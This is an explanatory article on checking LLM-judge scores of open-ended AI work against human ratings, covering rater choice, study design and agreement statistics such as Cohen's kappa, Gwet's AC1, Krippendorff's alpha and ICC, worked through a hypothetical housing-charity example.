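# Checking automated scores of open-ended AI work against human ratings: survey design and agreement statistics

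## What it means to check automated scores against people

Many tests of AI ability ask for open-ended work, such as a market report, a legal memo or advice to a patient. Evaluators can't grade such work with an answer key, because many different answers would be good, so somebody has to read and grade each one. Evaluators increasingly give that job to a second AI, a large language model (an AI system trained on text that writes replies to written requests). A model used this way is called an LLM judge, an autograder or simply a judge. To find out whether the judge's scores are reliable, researchers have people rate a sample of the same answers and compare the two sets of scores. If the scores agree closely enough, researchers often let the judge grade everything else alone.

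The statistics for such comparisons are older than language models. Researchers in medicine, psychology and education developed most of them to measure how much two doctors agree when reading the same scan, or two examiners when marking the same essay.

### Why open-ended tests need graders

A computer can mark multiple-choice questions against a key, which avoids this problem, but a model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI*. Short questions with one correct answer also test mainly what a model knows. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes longer written tasks that test whether a model can guide a user through scientific work. A computer scores the answers using guidance written by experts.

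Experts could do the scoring themselves, but it would take them a long time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, reports that an expert needed over an hour on average to compare one set of answers. With nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, experts would need roughly 2,000 hours, or a working year, for every AI model tested.

A judge is quick and cheap by comparison. It receives a prompt containing the task, the answer and scoring instructions, and returns a score, sometimes with a short justification. In one prompt reproduced in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), the model plays a worker with a given occupation and length of experience, reads a colleague's answer to a task, and states how a manager would view it. Kim (2026) observes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that evaluators typically justify replacing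 people with a judge by reporting a figure for agreement between the two. What that figure can justify depends on several distinctions it does not show.

### Items, ratings and raters

An item is one thing to be scored, usually one AI answer to one task, or a pair of answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly as the answer together with the rating instructions and the permitted responses. Under that definition, people asked "Is this helpful?" and a judge asked "Is this accurate and complete?" are rating different items, even if they read the same text. A rating is one rater's response to one item, and the rater may be a person or a judge.

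The target raters are the people whose judgments the automated scores should reproduce. They might be everyone who uses a product in a region, or licensed radiologists. The few people who take part in a study are a sample from that group, just as the items are a sample of all the answers.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

An automated judge is reliable if it gives the same essay the same score each time, such as 6 points on Monday and 6 again on Friday. It agrees with a human examiner if the examiner also gives the essay 6. Its scores are valid if they are right for their purpose, such as deciding whether to admit the writer to a course. Scores can be reliable and match an examiner's without being valid.

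The meanings of "reliability" and "agreement" vary between fields. According to Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, reliability in health research often means the ability of a measurement to tell subjects apart, and agreement means the degree to which scores are identical. If one examiner always gives exactly one point more than another, they separate strong essays from weak ones equally well but never give the same score.

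*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows measurement theory in linking random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Averaging many scores reduces random error, but it does not correct a systematic error, such as a judge always giving long answers higher scores.

Automated judges can be consistent and still fail to respond to changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether seven judges changed their verdicts after small edits to texts. On measures where 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when an edit preserved the meaning, but only 0.319 for responding when an edit changed it. They largely missed edits that stated a claim more firmly.

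Agreement among AI judges doesn't show that they agree with people either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, compared scores from three people and three AI judges on how comprehensive AI-written legal reasoning was. On a statistic where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judges reached 0.41 among themselves and the people 0.09. Yet each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average of the human scores. The researchers attribute this to a pattern that the models share. However, some of the weakness must come from the human average, which is unreliable because the three people agreed so little.

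### Whose judgment sets the standard

If a task has a correct answer, an evaluator can check an automated judge against it, but helpfulness has no such answer. Guerdan and colleagues point out that raters may reasonably disagree about how helpful a long reply is, or about whether a remark is toxic, which can depend on the culture it appears in. The evaluator then has to decide whose opinion matters for the purpose at hand and use those people's ratings as the standard. Lyu and Thompson, for example, compare judges with workers who rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations, and they state that they measure agreement with those workers, "not with an assumed objective truth".

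*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that an automated judge's agreement with people can depend heavily on which people are chosen as raters. The experiment used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, which three experts and five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had rated on four qualities. The same judge's scores correlated at about 0.55 with the experts' average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

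One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers had not clicked at random. But their ratings varied mainly with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, whereas the experts' ratings did separate the systems. The crowd panel was therefore consistent but of no use for comparing summarising systems. Narayanan could not establish why the panels diverged. They differed in procedure as well as expertise, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Although this is a single dataset, it shows that readers need to know which humans gave the ratings when a score is described as "validated against human ratings".

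Even well-chosen people can produce poor ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists common faults in human studies of machine-written text, such as undefined criteria and vague instructions, which each rater interprets in their own way. An automated judge that matches such ratings also reproduces the raters' confusion about what to score.

### Four ways to record a judgment

In the simplest format, raters accept or reject each output, for example by saying whether they would send a letter as it stands. The acceptance rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't distinguish rejected outputs that were nearly good enough from those that were very bad.

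A numerical scale keeps that difference. The survey behind Lyu and Thompson's work uses a scale from 1, for an answer that needs complete rework, to 9, for one of superior quality without edits. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient without edits. Scores of 7 or higher count as acceptable, so the scale can also be used to accept or reject answers. But people use scales differently, so one rater's 6 may be another's 8.

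Raters can instead choose between two answers, sometimes with a tie allowed. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran judges in this format with the usual precautions. They hid the names of the AI models and fixed the prompt and the analysis before collecting the results. They also had each judge compare every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. The swap was needed because the steadiest judge gave inconsistent results across the two orders for about one pair in ten, and the least steady for about one in five. A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is good enough, since both could be bad.

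When a rubric is a checklist, the rater marks each criterion, such as "states the deadline for an appeal", as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, note that some judges may also reply that they cannot assess a criterion. An evaluator can drop those replies, count them as unmet or keep them as a third category, and each choice measures something different about the judge. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses "rubric" more broadly for any grading framework with explicit criteria for each level of score.

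### What the scores are for

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to rank answers, for example to pick the best of five drafts. Lyu and Thompson imagine someone with paralegal experience who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on their nine-point scale, and an automated judge that scores the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries exactly as the worker does. But the worker scores three of the five as acceptable and the judge scores none as acceptable, so an evaluator who used the judge to estimate the share of acceptable work would report 0% instead of 60%.

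Scores can also be used to estimate a rate, such as the share of answers that are acceptable, the share that are toxic, or the share of contests that one AI model wins against another. For this use, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. If a judge wrongly accepts ten drafts in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others, its estimate of the share of acceptable drafts is still exactly right.

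Ranking AI models falls in between, because it depends only on the order of their average scores. A judge that is equally harsh on every model leaves that order unchanged, and random mistakes average out over many answers, but a judge that favours one company's style can change the order. Han and Kim tested five judges on 4,000 pairs of answers for which users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison website, had voted. Agreement with the individual votes was low, with a median of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, two of the judges ranked the nine AI models almost as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Another judge's rank correlation was only 0.17, and it favoured Anthropic's models far more than the voters did. Each pair had only one user's vote, so the low agreement on individual votes partly reflects the quirks of individual voters.

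### A validation study from start to finish

A hypothetical housing charity wants AI to draft replies to tenants' questions. It is choosing among six models, each of which has answered 500 questions, and wants to know what share of the 3,000 drafts its advisers could send unchanged. Having three advisers read every draft, at five minutes per reading, would take 750 hours of their time, so the charity considers using an automated judge.

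Before collecting any ratings, the charity decides what it will measure. The target raters are its own advisers, they will accept or reject each piece of work, and the charity will use the results to calculate a rate. It also writes down what result would satisfy it, because people who have already seen the numbers find reasons to accept them. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, a commentary by statistical consultants, urges researchers to decide on the rater population and the analysis plan at this stage, while they can still change what data they collect.

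The charity then draws 240 drafts, 40 from each model, at random within each type of question, so that the sample includes evictions as well as leaking taps. A sample with only leaking taps would make the judge look better than it is. The charity draws another 60 drafts for adjusting the judge's prompt and keeps them out of the final comparison. *Best Practice* gives this rule for tuning the AI models under test, and it applies to judges for the same reason: a prompt adjusted on certain drafts will look better on those drafts than on new ones.

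Three advisers now rate each of the 240 drafts, which takes 60 hours. They work alone and do not know which model wrote each draft. The judge then scores the same drafts, with its prompt frozen. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a real study, took similar care with its human raters, who saw neither one another's labels nor the judge's and worked from the exact prompt that the judge received.

Suppose two advisers agree on 80% of the drafts, and the judge agrees with an adviser on 77%. The advisers accept 58% of the drafts on average, and the judge accepts 71%.

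### Why human-human agreement is the yardstick

The judge agrees with an adviser on 77% of drafts, which is close to the roughly 80% on which two advisers agree with each other. When two advisers disagree about a draft, no judge can agree with both. Human-human agreement, meaning how far two target raters agree on the same items, therefore shows what level of agreement one could reasonably hope for from a judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives the usual form of this argument, treating human agreement as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective criteria. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judges' agreement with five experts fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts on all three scores, and the researchers took this as support for letting the judges score the whole test.

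Agreement between people is only a loose ceiling on an automated judge's agreement with them. Many studies compare the judge with the average of several people's ratings but compare people with one another individually. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so the judge is compared with a steadier target. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that the judge agreed with people better than they agreed with one another, and gave averaging as the likely reason.

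A fairer test compares one person's scores with the average of the others' scores. Narayanan ran this test and found agreement of about 0.76 for one expert, compared with 0.55 for the judge. The gap probably makes the judge look somewhat worse than it was, because the experts had seen each other's scores.

Agreement between human raters, the benchmark for an automated judge, also falls when raters are careless or their instructions are vague. People in the study of human rights cases agreed at only 0.09, and matching that level would not be evidence that an automated judge is good.

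The charity's advisers agree with each other reasonably well, and its automated judge agrees with them almost as well. Publishing the judge's acceptance share would still be a mistake, because it is 13 percentage points too high. The charity could rely on its advisers for that figure, or use their ratings of 240 drafts to correct the judge's. It might use the judge to choose among the six models if the judge overstates the acceptance share by about the same amount for each. But with only 40 drafts per model, each model's share is uncertain by some 15 points either way, so the sample can rule out only large differences in how much the judge favours each model.

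## Agreement statistics and what each one measures

In the housing charity's results, the judge and a typical adviser both accept 53 of every 100 drafts and both reject 24. The judge accepts 18 that the adviser rejects and rejects 5 that the adviser accepts. Every agreement statistic for accept-or-reject ratings is calculated from these four counts. Graded scores, such as 1 to 9, need other statistics because the size of a disagreement also matters.

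### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same rating:

percent agreement = items with the same rating ÷ all items

Raw agreement is easy to understand because it measures how often the judge gives the verdict an adviser would have given. For the charity, it is (53 + 24) ÷ 100, or 77%.

Two raters can agree often by chance. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a statistics text from the University of York, discusses a panel that reviewed whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. But suppose two reviewers each call 80% of cases appropriate and pick those cases at random. Both will choose "appropriate" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "inappropriate" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68%. The same thing happens with AI judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety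 Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges gave most answers the same label, such as "safe", and their raw agreement was much higher than their agreement beyond chance.

On a scale with many points, exact agreement can understate how closely raters agree. Three AI judges in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, gave the same score only 59% of the time on a five-point scale, but were within one point of each other 92% of the time. The researchers therefore preferred the within-one figure. However, two people who picked any of the five points at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

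### Sensitivity, specificity and F1

Percent agreement doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. For that, an evaluator treats the person's rating as the standard and calculates:

sensitivity (also called recall) = answers both accept ÷ answers the person accepts

specificity = answers both reject ÷ answers the person rejects

precision = answers both accept ÷ answers the judge accepts

The charity's judge has a sensitivity of 53 ÷ 58, or 91%, and a specificity of 24 ÷ 42, or 57%. It rarely stops a draft that an adviser would approve, but it lets through 43% of the drafts that an adviser would stop. In medicine, these statistics compare a rater with the truth, such as whether a patient has an illness, but here they compare the judge with a person who may also be wrong.

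F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × answers both accept ÷ (2 × answers both accept + all disagreements)

For the charity, F1 is 106 ÷ 129, or 0.82. The formula leaves out joint rejections, so F1 depends on which verdict the evaluator counts as positive. If the charity cares about finding bad drafts and computes F1 for rejections, the result is 48 ÷ 71, or 0.68. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, here 0.75.

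Rao and Callison-Burch point out that percent agreement, F1 and kappa (explained next) stay the same if the counts of the two kinds of mistake are swapped. Suppose the charity's judge had wrongly rejected 18 drafts and wrongly accepted 5, instead of the reverse. All three statistics would be unchanged, but the charity would mostly be throwing away good letters rather than sending bad ones. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask researchers to publish all four counts, or at least precision and recall.

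### Cohen's kappa

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, proposed the best-known correction for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the shares of items that the two raters put in each category, then adding the products. The charity's judge accepts 71% of drafts and an adviser accepts 58%, so chance agreement is 0.71 × 0.58 + 0.29 × 0.42 = 0.53. They agree on 77% of drafts, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.51. Two advisers who each accept 58% and agree on 80% of drafts have a kappa of 0.59.

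Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse. Many researchers attach labels such as "moderate" to ranges of kappa, but those labels are conventions.

Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal on accept-or-reject data. Spearman's correlation, for instance, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. Two possible ratings give only two ranks, and replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order doesn't change Pearson's correlation. Reporting several of these statistics therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

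Kappa differs slightly from that shared number, which Rao and Callison-Burch call phi. The two are equal if the judge and the person accept the same share of answers, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using the gap to see how far the judge's acceptance rate has drifted from the human one, but the gap can be small even when the drift is large. The charity's phi is 0.53 and its kappa is 0.51, although the judge's acceptance rate is 13 percentage points too high. Comparing the two acceptance rates directly shows the drift much more clearly.

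A kappa is also only comparable with a percentage if both come from the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers for which experts had chosen a winner or declared a tie. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but with kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that would turn 85% into a kappa of 0.78. More likely, the percentages leave out the pairs that experts had called ties, while the kappas appear to include them.

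### One percentage, two kappas

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything. If an automated judge and a person each rate 100 answers and disagree on ten, kappa will be lower when nearly all the answers are acceptable than when about half are.

| | Mostly acceptable answers | Evenly split answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| Only the judge accepts | 5 | 5 |
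| Only the person accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement in kappa's formula | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement in AC1's formula | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 90% |
| Specificity | 50% | 90% |

The judge and the person disagree on ten of the 100 answers in each set, so they agree on 90%. In the set with mostly acceptable answers, each rater accepts 90. Two raters who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. The judge and the person exceed that by 8 percentage points out of a possible 18, so kappa is 8 ÷ 18 = 0.44. In the evenly split set, chance agreement is only 50%. The judge and the person exceed it by 40 points out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.80. Kappa is lower in the first set because ten disagreements are more than half of the possible improvement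 over chance there, compared with a fifth in the second set.

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox. Statisticians still disagree about whether the low kappa is a fault in the statistic or a correct warning.

### Does kappa mislead, or does AC1?

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa is at fault because raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing. Cohen's formula estimates chance agreement as though every rating might be a guess. But if two careful raters both accept 90% of answers, the most likely reason is that most of the answers are good.

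Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa's equation and changes the chance term. Chance agreement becomes the probability that somebody guesses, multiplied by the probability that the raters agree if somebody does. A guess between two options produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two raters' acceptance shares. This quantity is 1 if the raters accept half the answers and 0 if they accept all of them. The result is:

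chance agreement for AC1 = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

With p at 0.9 and observed agreement at 0.90, chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. For more than two categories, chance agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this chance term cannot exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

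In one of Gwet's examples, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03, which would mean that the raters did worse than chance. AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94.

Gwet's analysis also shows why kappas from different tests are hard to compare. According to Gwet's equations, two raters who each judge about 95% of good items and about 95% of bad items correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, have a kappa of 0.81 if half the items are good and 0.45 if 95% are good. In simulations where 95% of items had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the true value, and AC1 was within 1% of it. These simulations are not a fully independent test of AC1, because Gwet calculated the "true value" from the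 model behind AC1, in which a rater either knows the right category or tosses a coin. Real raters also make mistakes that aren't random guesses, such as accepting a persuasive answer that contains a false claim.

The argument for kappa is that it reflects how well raters identify the rarer category. In Gwet's example, one rater thought the trait was missing in two people and the other thought it was missing in five, with no overlap, so there is no evidence that either rater can recognise a missing trait. Similarly, the judge in the mostly acceptable set passed half of the answers that the person rejected, compared with a tenth in the evenly split set. When both raters accept the same share of answers, as here, kappa equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so the low kappa comes from the poor specificity: 0.94 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.44.

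If a person accepts 90 out of 100 answers, a judge that accepts every answer without reading it will agree with that person on 90% of them. Its kappa is 0, but its AC1 is 0.89, slightly higher than that of the judge that rejected half the bad answers.

For an evaluator who needs a judge to tell good answers from bad ones, AC1 is therefore riskier than kappa. Kappa is very imprecise in lopsided samples. In Gwet's simulations with 100 items, kappa typically varied by about 0.16 from one sample to the next, and AC1 by about 0.03. A low kappa may mean that the judge is poor, or only that the sample contained few bad answers. An evaluator can tell these apart by reporting specificity with its counts, here 5 out of 10, and by having people rate more answers of the kind they tend to reject. Evaluators who report AC1 should not use the labels made for kappa, because *Some common statistical methods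 for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the values are not comparable.

### Weighted kappa

On a nine-point scale, a 6 and a 7 are nearly the same verdict, while a 1 and a 9 are opposites. Ordinary kappa counts both pairs simply as disagreements. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed disagreement ÷ average disagreement expected by chance)

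The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. Linear weights count a two-point gap twice as much as a one-point gap, and quadratic weights count it four times as much. The researcher calculates the expected disagreement by pairing each of the judge's scores with each of the person's scores, regardless of which answers they belong to.

Partial credit makes a large difference if most disagreements are small. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored 43 answers from a chatbot about university policy as 0, 1 or 2 for correctness. They were unanimous on 55.8% of the answers, but many of the splits were between 1 and 2. Linear-weighted kappa averaged 0.60 across the pairs of raters. The researchers preferred this weighted measure to Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters that gives no partial credit, which was lower.

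The choice of weights can also change the conclusion, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researcher states the weights. In Lyu and Thompson's example of five case summaries, a worker gives scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two scores for each summary are four points apart. If the scores are paired at random, the average gap is also four points, because no judge score is higher than any worker score. Linear-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4 ÷ 4 = 0. With quadratic weights, the average squared gap is 16 and the squared gap expected by chance is 20, so kappa is 1 − 16 ÷ 20 = 0.20.

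### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and any type of scale, and it tolerates missing ratings, according to Krippendorff's guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021). The researcher picks a measure of disagreement to suit the scale. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores with equal steps between them, disagreement is the squared difference. For ordered categories whose steps may be unequal, it depends on how many ratings fall between the two categories. Because of this flexibility, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) use alpha in *ALTRA-TEST* for panels whose members rate different items. They add that readers should expect lower values on subjective tasks than on clear-cut ones.

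Alpha estimates chance disagreement differently from kappa. It pools the ratings from all the raters and measures how far apart two ratings drawn from that pool would be on average. For the five summaries, two scores for the same summary have an average squared difference of 16, while two scores drawn from the pool of ten have an average squared difference of 13.3. Alpha is therefore 1 − 16 ÷ 13.3 = −0.20, which is negative because scores for the same summary are further apart than scores picked at random. Quadratic-weighted kappa is positive for the same scores because its chance pairs always take one score from each rater, so the judge's harshness increases the expected disagreement too. Many of alpha's random pairs come from a single rater, so harshness increases its expected disagreement by less.

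Random disagreement and a constant difference of a few points can both produce a low alpha, and you can't tell which it is from alpha alone. On accept-or-reject data, alpha also has kappa's problem with lopsided samples, and if the data are complete, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate that the two differ by about 0.001 for 100 items, three raters and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, so there is no reason to report both.

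Human-human and judge-human agreement need separate calculations. If a researcher calculates a single alpha for one automated judge and three people, three of the six pairs of raters are human-human, so strong agreement among the people can hide the judge's disagreement with all of them.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends Cohen's kappa only for two fixed raters who rate every item, Fleiss' kappa or alpha for larger panels, and alpha where ratings are missing. It calls any other use of Cohen's kappa a "silent validity failure". That is too strict, because researchers have long calculated kappa for each pair of raters and averaged the results, as *Unjamming Deferrals* does. The mistake is to calculate a single kappa from three people's ratings as though they came from one person.

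### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each item, take the judge's score minus the judge's average and multiply it by the person's score minus the person's average. Then:

Pearson's correlation = average of these products ÷ (standard deviation of the judge's scores × standard deviation of the person's scores)

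Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only whether the judge and the person put the answers in the same order. If there are no ties, it has a short form, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items:

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Both correlations range from −1 to 1, and both equal 1 for the five summaries, because subtracting four points from every score changes neither the straight-line relationship nor the order. Correlations are therefore suitable for checking whether a judge can rank answers, but not whether its scores mean the same thing as a worker's.

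Kendall's tau, another measure of order, counts the pairs of items that two raters put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders (*Metric Match*, 2026). Lyu and Thompson use a related measure, pair accuracy. For every pair of answers to the same task that workers scored differently, the judge gets 1 if it puts them in the same order as the workers did, 0 if it puts them in the opposite order and ½ if it scores them equally. Comparing answers within a task matters because a correlation over all answers can be high merely because the judge's scores track task difficulty.

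A correlation also needs scores that vary. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, compared an automated judge with human reviewers on 15 solutions written by AI models. On some criteria the judge gave all 15 the same score, which made Pearson's correlation undefined because its formula then divides by zero. Correlation also tends to be higher in a sample with both terrible and excellent answers than in a sample of middling ones, even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

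### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out its main forms for rater studies in 1979. The two that matter most for automated judges are the absolute-agreement form, which counts a constant gap between raters as error, and the consistency form, which ignores it.

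Both forms start by splitting the variation in scores into three averages, called mean squares. MSR measures differences between items, MSC measures differences between raters, and MSE measures what is left over. With n items and k raters:

consistency ICC = (MSR − MSE) ÷ (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

absolute-agreement ICC = (MSR − MSE) ÷ (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) ÷ n)

With five summaries and two raters, n is 5 and k is 2. The summaries' average scores run from 3 to 7, which gives an MSR of 5. The worker's average is 7 and the judge's is 3, which gives an MSC of 40. No other variation remains in the scores, so MSE is 0. The consistency ICC is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 5 ÷ (5 + 2 × 40 ÷ 5) = 5 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.24.

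Unlike Pearson's correlation, the consistency ICC falls if the judge's scores are more or less spread out than the person's. If the judge had scored the summaries 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, Pearson's correlation would still be 1, but the consistency ICC would be 0.80.

A third form, the one-way ICC, doesn't separate constant gaps from random error. According to *krippendorffsalpha*, the guide to a software package, alpha with squared differences arises naturally from the same statistical model. The two values are close for the five summaries, at −0.23 for the one-way ICC and −0.20 for alpha.

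All forms of the ICC depend on how varied the items are. If every answer in a sample is about equally good, the ICC will be low even if the judge is never more than a point away from the person. Researchers need to name the form they used, because some forms ignore a constant difference between raters, and a judge whose scores are all four points too low could still have an ICC of 0.9. They also need to say whether they calculated the ICC for a single rater or for the average of several, since averages give higher values.

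### Mean bias and acceptance share

Mean bias is the simplest check on the level of a judge's scores:

mean bias = judge's average score − human average score on the same items

For the five summaries, the difference is 3 − 7 = −4. It is in the units of the scale, so a reader can see that the judge is harsh and by how much.

But errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a mean bias near zero does not show that individual scores are right. The judges in *M-GATE* scored 0.21 points lower than people on average, but their mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap regardless of direction, was 0.69 points. Any report of mean bias should also include the mean absolute error.

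A small mean bias does not guarantee a correct acceptance share either. For the five summaries, a bias of −4 readily explains the gap between 60% and 0% at a pass mark of 7. But one judge that Lyu and Thompson tested had a mean bias of only +0.12 on the nine-point scale, and its acceptance share was 17.3 percentage points too high. Its scores were bunched near the pass mark, so small errors caused many answers to pass.

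Evaluators who want to estimate a share should therefore compare the shares themselves:

error in acceptance share = (answers only the judge accepts − answers only the person accepts) ÷ all answers

For the charity this is (18 − 5) ÷ 100, or 13 percentage points. In the two sets of 100 answers it is zero, even for the judge with a kappa of 0.44.

### Checklists and answers the judge cannot assess

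A rubric with several criteria produces several ratings per answer, so researchers must choose how to calculate agreement across them. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria. Answers meet the first 80% of the time, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.9. Answers meet the second 5% of the time, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but a single kappa calculated from all the ratings together is near 0.85. This pooled kappa is high partly because anyone who knew that answers usually meet the first criterion and rarely meet the second would get most ratings right. A researcher could also calculate agreement on each answer's final result, such as pass or fail. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three figures if a rubric has more than a handful of criteria.

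They also compare three ways of handling "cannot assess" replies, from either the person or the judge, on one set of 100 ratings. Dropping every item with such a reply leaves 70 ratings, with 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting those replies as "unmet" gives 70% and 0.39, and keeping them as a third category gives 60% and 0.37. The differences are modest, but the first method covers only the 70 cases that both raters were willing to assess, so a judge could improve its results by declining the hard ones.

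The uncertainty around any of these figures also depends on how ratings are grouped by answer, because a judge that misreads one answer may get five criteria wrong at once. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise researchers to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole answers, with all their criteria, rather than single ratings.

### Matching the statistic to the use

*SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI models clarify scientific problems with a user, used Cohen's kappa and percent agreement for yes-or-no ratings, quadratic-weighted kappa for an ordered scale, and Spearman's correlation and mean absolute error for continuous scores. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise advise researchers to name the type of rating before choosing a statistic, but the intended use matters just as much.

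| Answer format | Intended use | Main statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Decide about individual answers | Cohen's kappa | All four counts, sensitivity and specificity |
| Accept or reject | Estimate the share of acceptable answers | Error in acceptance share | The same error for each AI model |
| Checklist of criteria | Mark each criterion as met or unmet | Kappa or macro F1 for each criterion | Share of "cannot assess" replies |
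| Choice between two answers | Pick the better answer | Percent agreement and kappa on the same pairs | The rule for ties |
| Choice between two answers | Rank AI models | Spearman's correlation between the models' human and judge win rates | Error in each model's win rate |
| Ordered scale, such as 1 to 9 | Rank answers to the same task | Pair accuracy within tasks | Share of pairs the judge ties |
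| Ordered scale, such as 1 to 9 | Use each score as it stands | Quadratic-weighted kappa or absolute-agreement ICC | Mean bias and mean absolute error |
| Ordered scale with a pass mark | Estimate the share of acceptable answers | Error in acceptance share at the pass mark | Mean bias and spread of scores |
| Continuous score, such as 0 to 100 | Compare the average scores of AI models | Mean bias for each model | Absolute-agreement ICC |
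| Any format, with several people or missing ratings | Measure human-human agreement | Krippendorff's alpha with a difference measure that suits the scale | Percent agreement |

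## A survey of workers rating AI answers to job tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, reports how workers rated AI answers to written tasks from their own occupations. The set of ratings is unusually large. The July 2026 version contains 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 concrete exercises, which represent 6,648 job tasks.

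The researchers wanted to know whether AI gets better at many kinds of work at once or masters a few kinds suddenly. Lyu and Thompson later used an extract of the ratings to test automated judges, which was not the survey's original purpose.

### From a job description to five answers

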